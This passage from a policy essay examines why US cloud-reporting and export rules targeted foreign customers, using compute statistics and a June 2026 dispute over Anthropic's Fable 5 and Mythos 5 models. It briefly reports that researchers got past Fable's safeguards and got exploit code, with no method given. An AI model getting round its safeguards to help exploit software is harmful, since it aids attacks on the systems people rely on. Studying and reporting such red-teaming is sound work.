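But officials can know that a laboratory exists without knowing when it starts a training run or how large the run is. Since Trump ended the mandatory reports, they have depended more on what developers choose to tell them. Egan and Heim wanted to use cloud providers' information to check whether companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises.

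The 2024 proposal made no exception for famous foreign laboratories, so being well known isn't a good reason to treat American customers differently. Screening matters more for little-known customers, such as a new Delaware company with unclear funding that suddenly wants 100,000 chips.

There is therefore a fairly strong case for checking very large users regardless of nationality, but only a weak one for checking every American who rents a server. Even checks on very large users would miss some of the most important developers, because when a company such as Google trains a model on its own machines, there is no cloud customer to check. Egan and Heim left open the possibility of applying their scheme to companies' internal computing, and SB 1047 covered such companies through its separate rules for developers. Without a similar provision, a developer rich enough to build its own data centre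 could avoid the checks.

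## What the foreign focus shows about the purpose of compute visibility

If there is a good case for checking everyone who rents a huge cluster, why did the government plan to collect reports only on foreigners? A critic might answer that officials didn't care much about dangerous AI and wanted the information for something else. They could plausibly have wanted it for any of three purposes:

- to trace foreign hackers who rent American servers
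- to keep computing power away from rivals, above all China
- to oversee the development of dangerous AI models

Each purpose requires a different rule. Tracing hackers requires names and access logs for everyone abroad who rents even one cheap server, whether or not they use it for AI. Keeping computing power from China requires information about Chinese customers who rent a lot of chips and a way to refuse them, but no information about a hospital in Toronto. Overseeing dangerous AI requires information about every very large training run, including those in San Francisco, and about what the finished models can do.

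Commerce's 2024 proposal mostly looks like a rule for tracing hackers, since it covered servers of any size and customers from every foreign country. The proposal's reporting requirement for AI training is harder to explain as a way to trace hackers, who don't rent 100,000 chips with stolen credit cards.

### The blind spot

On March 25, 2021, two months after Trump signed his order, General Paul Nakasone testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee about SolarWinds and a separate hack of Microsoft's software. Nakasone ran both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. He said that foreign hackers no longer just attacked from abroad but used infrastructure inside the United States, "and there is a blind spot for us not being able to see them". When he said "we can't see all of the dots", he was complaining that the agencies lacked information, rather than that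 they had failed to connect it.

The head of the NSA described two gaps in what the government could see. First, companies faced legal barriers and disincentives to reporting intrusions to the government, so officials struggled to understand the whole of an attack. Second, his agencies could follow hackers abroad but lost them when they moved onto American networks. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* reports that he said hackers could quickly sign up with an American internet provider, do their work, and take everything down before investigators got a warrant.

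Some of his language sounded broader than watching foreigners, as when he told the senators that the government had to "see what is happening in terms of the broad depth of our nation". But he also said that his own authorities were "rightly outside of the country". The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a blind spot* (2021) noted that he did not ask for more power to track foreign hackers on American infrastructure. According to Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021), he repeated in April that he wasn't seeking new legal authority, and intelligence leaders wanted better partnerships with companies instead.

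A foreign-only identity rule fits this complaint closely. It gives the NSA no new power to watch American networks, but it lets investigators find out which foreigners are renting servers on them. Nakasone testified too late to have influenced Trump's order, but he described the same problem, and his testimony had nothing to do with AI. The White House statement released with the order was not about AI either. In it, the White House complained that foreigners could prepare attacks on critical infrastructure "with anonymity".

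By 2024, officials were giving two reasons for the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented its proposal as a response to both the national security risks of "frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones, and malicious actors' abuse of American clouds. The explanation in the proposal itself, which carried out orders from both Trump and Biden, is narrower. Commerce wrote that large-scale rented computing had raised "considerable concern about the identities of entities" behind certain training runs, and the harm it was concerned about was hacking by foreigners. This account of the threat doesn't include biological weapons or models that evade human control, though Biden raised concerns about both elsewhere in his order.

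Commerce said it didn't make providers verify Americans because Trump's order was about foreigners. It didn't argue that Americans were safer customers, so its explanation is little evidence of what officials thought of American AI developers.

The bureau's choice of office probably also contributed to the rule's foreign focus. The rule belonged to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, whose job is to carry out IEEPA orders that protect American networks from foreign adversaries, so almost any rule it wrote would have been about foreigners.

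### The argument that safety was not the purpose

The critic's argument can be put like this:

1. To oversee AI for safety, the government needs to see whoever trains dangerous models, whatever their nationality.
2. The cloud rules would have shown it only foreign customers' training runs.
3. Neither the law nor any other policy explains why the rules left out Americans.
4. So safety wasn't the purpose of the rules.

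This is a decent argument, and part of it survives. But it depends on ignoring what else the government was doing in 2024.

### Who trains the largest models

The need to see American developers is easy to support, because they train most of the largest models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed 33 models as of mid-2025 that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Sorted by the developer's home country, they look like this:

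| Country | Models at or above 10^25 operations | Estimated above 10^26 | Largest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| China | 4 | 0 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 0 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch calls its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. It gives no figure for eight of the American models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more American models could be above 10^26.

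If Commerce had finished its rule in 2024 and kept the interim threshold, American cloud providers would have had no foreign models on this list to report by the middle of 2025. The largest Chinese model had used about a third of the computing needed to reach that threshold.

That would probably have changed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast dates from May 2025 and doesn't divide the models by country. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. A Chinese developer that started at 3.6 × 10^25 operations and kept that pace would pass 10^26 in under eight months.

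The same pattern holds for model capabilities. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A government that relied on foreign training runs to learn about dangerous abilities would usually have been looking at models well behind the best American ones, where those abilities would probably have appeared first.

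It's harder to say how many of these models were trained on American clouds, because Epoch's list doesn't record whose machines each developer used. The developers behind the two largest runs get their computing differently. xAI trained Grok-3 in its own data centre, so there was no cloud customer to report. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon site it uses, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, seven times the interim test's threshold for a cluster. A cloud rule that included Americans would therefore have covered Anthropic but not xAI.

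The government wouldn't have needed to question many companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and all but Meta are major cloud providers. Those providers could have told Commerce about their biggest American customers as easily as their biggest foreign ones.

So a government concerned with safety needs to see American training runs, but not necessarily through a cloud provider.

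### The reports from American developers

The cloud rules would have made only foreign training runs visible, but the government had another source of information about domestic ones. From January 2024, Commerce was surveying American developers under the Defense Production Act. The cloud rules' foreign focus therefore doesn't show that the government was indifferent to domestic training, just as customs inspections of imported food don't show indifference to the safety of food grown in Ohio, which other inspectors check.

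The best reply to the critic is that IEEPA's limits explain why the identity checks left out Americans. Those limits are a weaker explanation for leaving Americans out of the training reports. But for about a year, until January 2025, developer reports under a separate policy filled most of that gap, which explains the omission.

The contents of the two sets of reports also suggest that they had different purposes. Only American developers would have had to report safety test results, and only they faced a lower threshold for biology models. The foreign reports mostly identified the customer, and they covered only models that could be of some use for hacking. If Biden's officials had wanted the foreign reports mainly for AI safety, they would probably have included biology.

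The rules probably focus on foreign customers because Biden put most of the safety oversight into the developer reports. The cloud reports were meant to find foreigners who might train a large model and use it in an attack.

A critic could answer that officials who were really worried about dangerous AI would have wanted cloud companies to confirm what American developers said. That criticism is fair, and it suggests that officials trusted American laboratories more than foreign ones or didn't want a bigger fight with Congress over the Defense Production Act. But officials could still have cared about safety while trusting American laboratories too much.

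The critic's conclusion also assumes that the rules had only one purpose. The critic would be right to make the more modest claim that the foreign training reports could not have been an adequate way to oversee dangerous AI on their own, because they would have left out nearly everyone building it.

### Was it about China?

Rented computing matters a lot to Chinese AI companies because they have little of their own. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It also notes that Chinese laboratories could get more computing power by smuggling chips or renting them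 through the cloud.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of roughly two million.

Renting can compete with smuggling as a source of computing power. Tencent's deal with Oracle was for 100,000 chips. If each is as powerful as an H100, this one contract equals about 15 percent of all the AI computing power smuggled into China through 2025, and about 5 percent of all the AI computing power in the country. The 2,000 B200s that ByteDance got in Norway provide much less, equivalent to about 4,600 H100s by the export regulations' measure of computing power.

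Both of these deals involve data centres outside the United States, and only Oracle is an American company. The deals show that Chinese companies want to rent American chips and can find sellers, but not how much those companies rent in US locations such as Virginia or whether they use the chips for training. The 2024 proposal would have given Commerce some of that information, and officials worried about China would surely have wanted it.

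The proposal was badly designed for holding China back, though. Reporting a training run would not have stopped it. The interim threshold was nearly three times the size of the largest Chinese run on Epoch's list, so every Chinese developer could have kept renting without appearing in a report. The same duties also applied to customers in London, Seoul and Toronto, which would have annoyed allies for no benefit. Officials may well have had China in mind as a secondary purpose, but if their main goal had been to keep computing power from Chinese companies, they would have written a different rule.

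The Treasury and the National Security Council did write such a rule, which Commerce issued in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its remote-access rule was meant to stop people from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It wanted the limits on renting chips to match the limits on shipping them. Its press release doesn't mention hackers or the risks of frontier models. The contrast with 2024 makes it less likely that the earlier proposal was mainly about rivals, because the government was willing to say so when it had that aim.

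### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government became worried about an American model that was already on sale, and again aimed its order at foreigners. The episode wasn't about renting computers, but it is a useful test of how much we can infer about a government's worries from a rule that covers only foreigners.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce that a company needs an export licence for something. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its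 own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. A US official confirmed to reporters that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was shutting off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

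Cloud companies had complained for years about having to check every customer to find the foreign ones. Anthropic couldn't do it in time, so its American customers lost their service too. Lutnick also drew the line between foreign and American customers more strictly than Trump's 2021 order did. His version would have barred the Chinese student in Boston, who is a US person under the cloud rules, so checking customers' locations wouldn't have been enough.

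A report by researchers at Amazon had alarmed the government. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, so that it identified vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

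Lutnick gave a different kind of reason. He warned in his letter that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. This stated concern about rivals doesn't fit the order very well, because the licence requirement also covered Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers. The letter also didn't mention criminals in the United States, who could use a technique for getting past the safeguards just as well.

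The legal powers available probably explain more. Lutnick relied on export control law, which covers what reaches foreigners, and he stretched it a long way. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology, that it had said in published opinions that remote access to cloud software isn't an export, and that using the military-intelligence provisions against every foreigner was "without precedent". One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers. But even stretched this far, the law gave Lutnick no obvious way to stop Americans from using the model.

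Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have no choice but to send private, one-off orders like this directive. If so, an official who thought the model was too dangerous for anybody to use might still have had to write a letter about foreigners, so the letter's wording is weak evidence of what worried him. Just Security also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February, so the motive may not have been purely about security.

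How the dispute ended suggests that officials were worried about the model as well as who used it. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time for every user. Commerce's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models so that officials could test them before release. This evidence isn't conclusive, because blocking a technique for everyone also blocks it for Russian intelligence, but testing the safeguards would be an indirect way to address a concern only about nationality.

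Compute visibility would have been little help here. The government already knew who had trained Fable and had worked with Anthropic on testing the safeguards before the launch. It learned about the bypass because researchers tested the finished model. A report listing the number of chips and the dates of the training run wouldn't have revealed the bypass, whether the developer was American or foreign.

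### What happened after January 2025

A critic could still argue that, given the order of events, safety looks like a pretext that officials dropped once they no longer needed it. Trump ended the reports from American developers after about a year, and controls on Chinese customers grew over the next two years.

Trump ended the foreign training reports on the same day as the domestic ones, by revoking the same order. If the foreign reports had really been a tool against rivals, he had a good reason to keep them, and the emergency powers behind them were still available. He hasn't brought them back in almost two years. Commerce has instead expanded licensing, which lets it refuse a customer. After January 2025, then, Commerce narrowed its attention from all foreigners to companies from a list of countries, and it stopped trying to watch large training runs and concentrated on controlling the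 chips.

The people in charge had also changed. Trump's first administration wrote the identity rule with hackers in mind, Biden's added AI training, and Trump's second dropped the training reports and tightened the chip rules. Trump's actions in 2025 are therefore very weak evidence of what Biden's officials wanted in 2023. They do show that the Biden arrangement was fragile, because a successor could cancel it on his first day in office. Biden never got a statute for it, perhaps because he didn't think it was important enough to justify the political effort, or because he didn't expect Congress to pass one.

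Biden's last year in office is better evidence, because it shows that officials put export controls first when time was short. The comment period on the cloud proposal closed on April 29, 2024, and Commerce didn't finish the rule in the almost nine months that remained. It didn't propose permanent reporting requirements for American developers until September, and it didn't finish those either. Yet in its last week the administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a far more complicated set of export controls.

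Some of this has a more innocent explanation, since Commerce can issue export rules quickly because it is allowed to skip the usual public consultation. Both the foreign and the American reports were left waiting, so the delay doesn't show that officials valued one over the other. It suggests that they cared less about compute visibility of any kind than about control over the chips.

The government remained interested in American models after 2025. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with officials on releasing their most advanced models. The day Lutnick sent his second letter to Anthropic, another developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government. At the government's request, it was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials (Mayer Brown). This kind of cooperation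 gives the government a fair amount of visibility without any reporting duty, but only when a model is nearly ready for sale and only from developers who choose to cooperate. It would not alert officials to a little-known Delaware company that rented 100,000 chips and told nobody.
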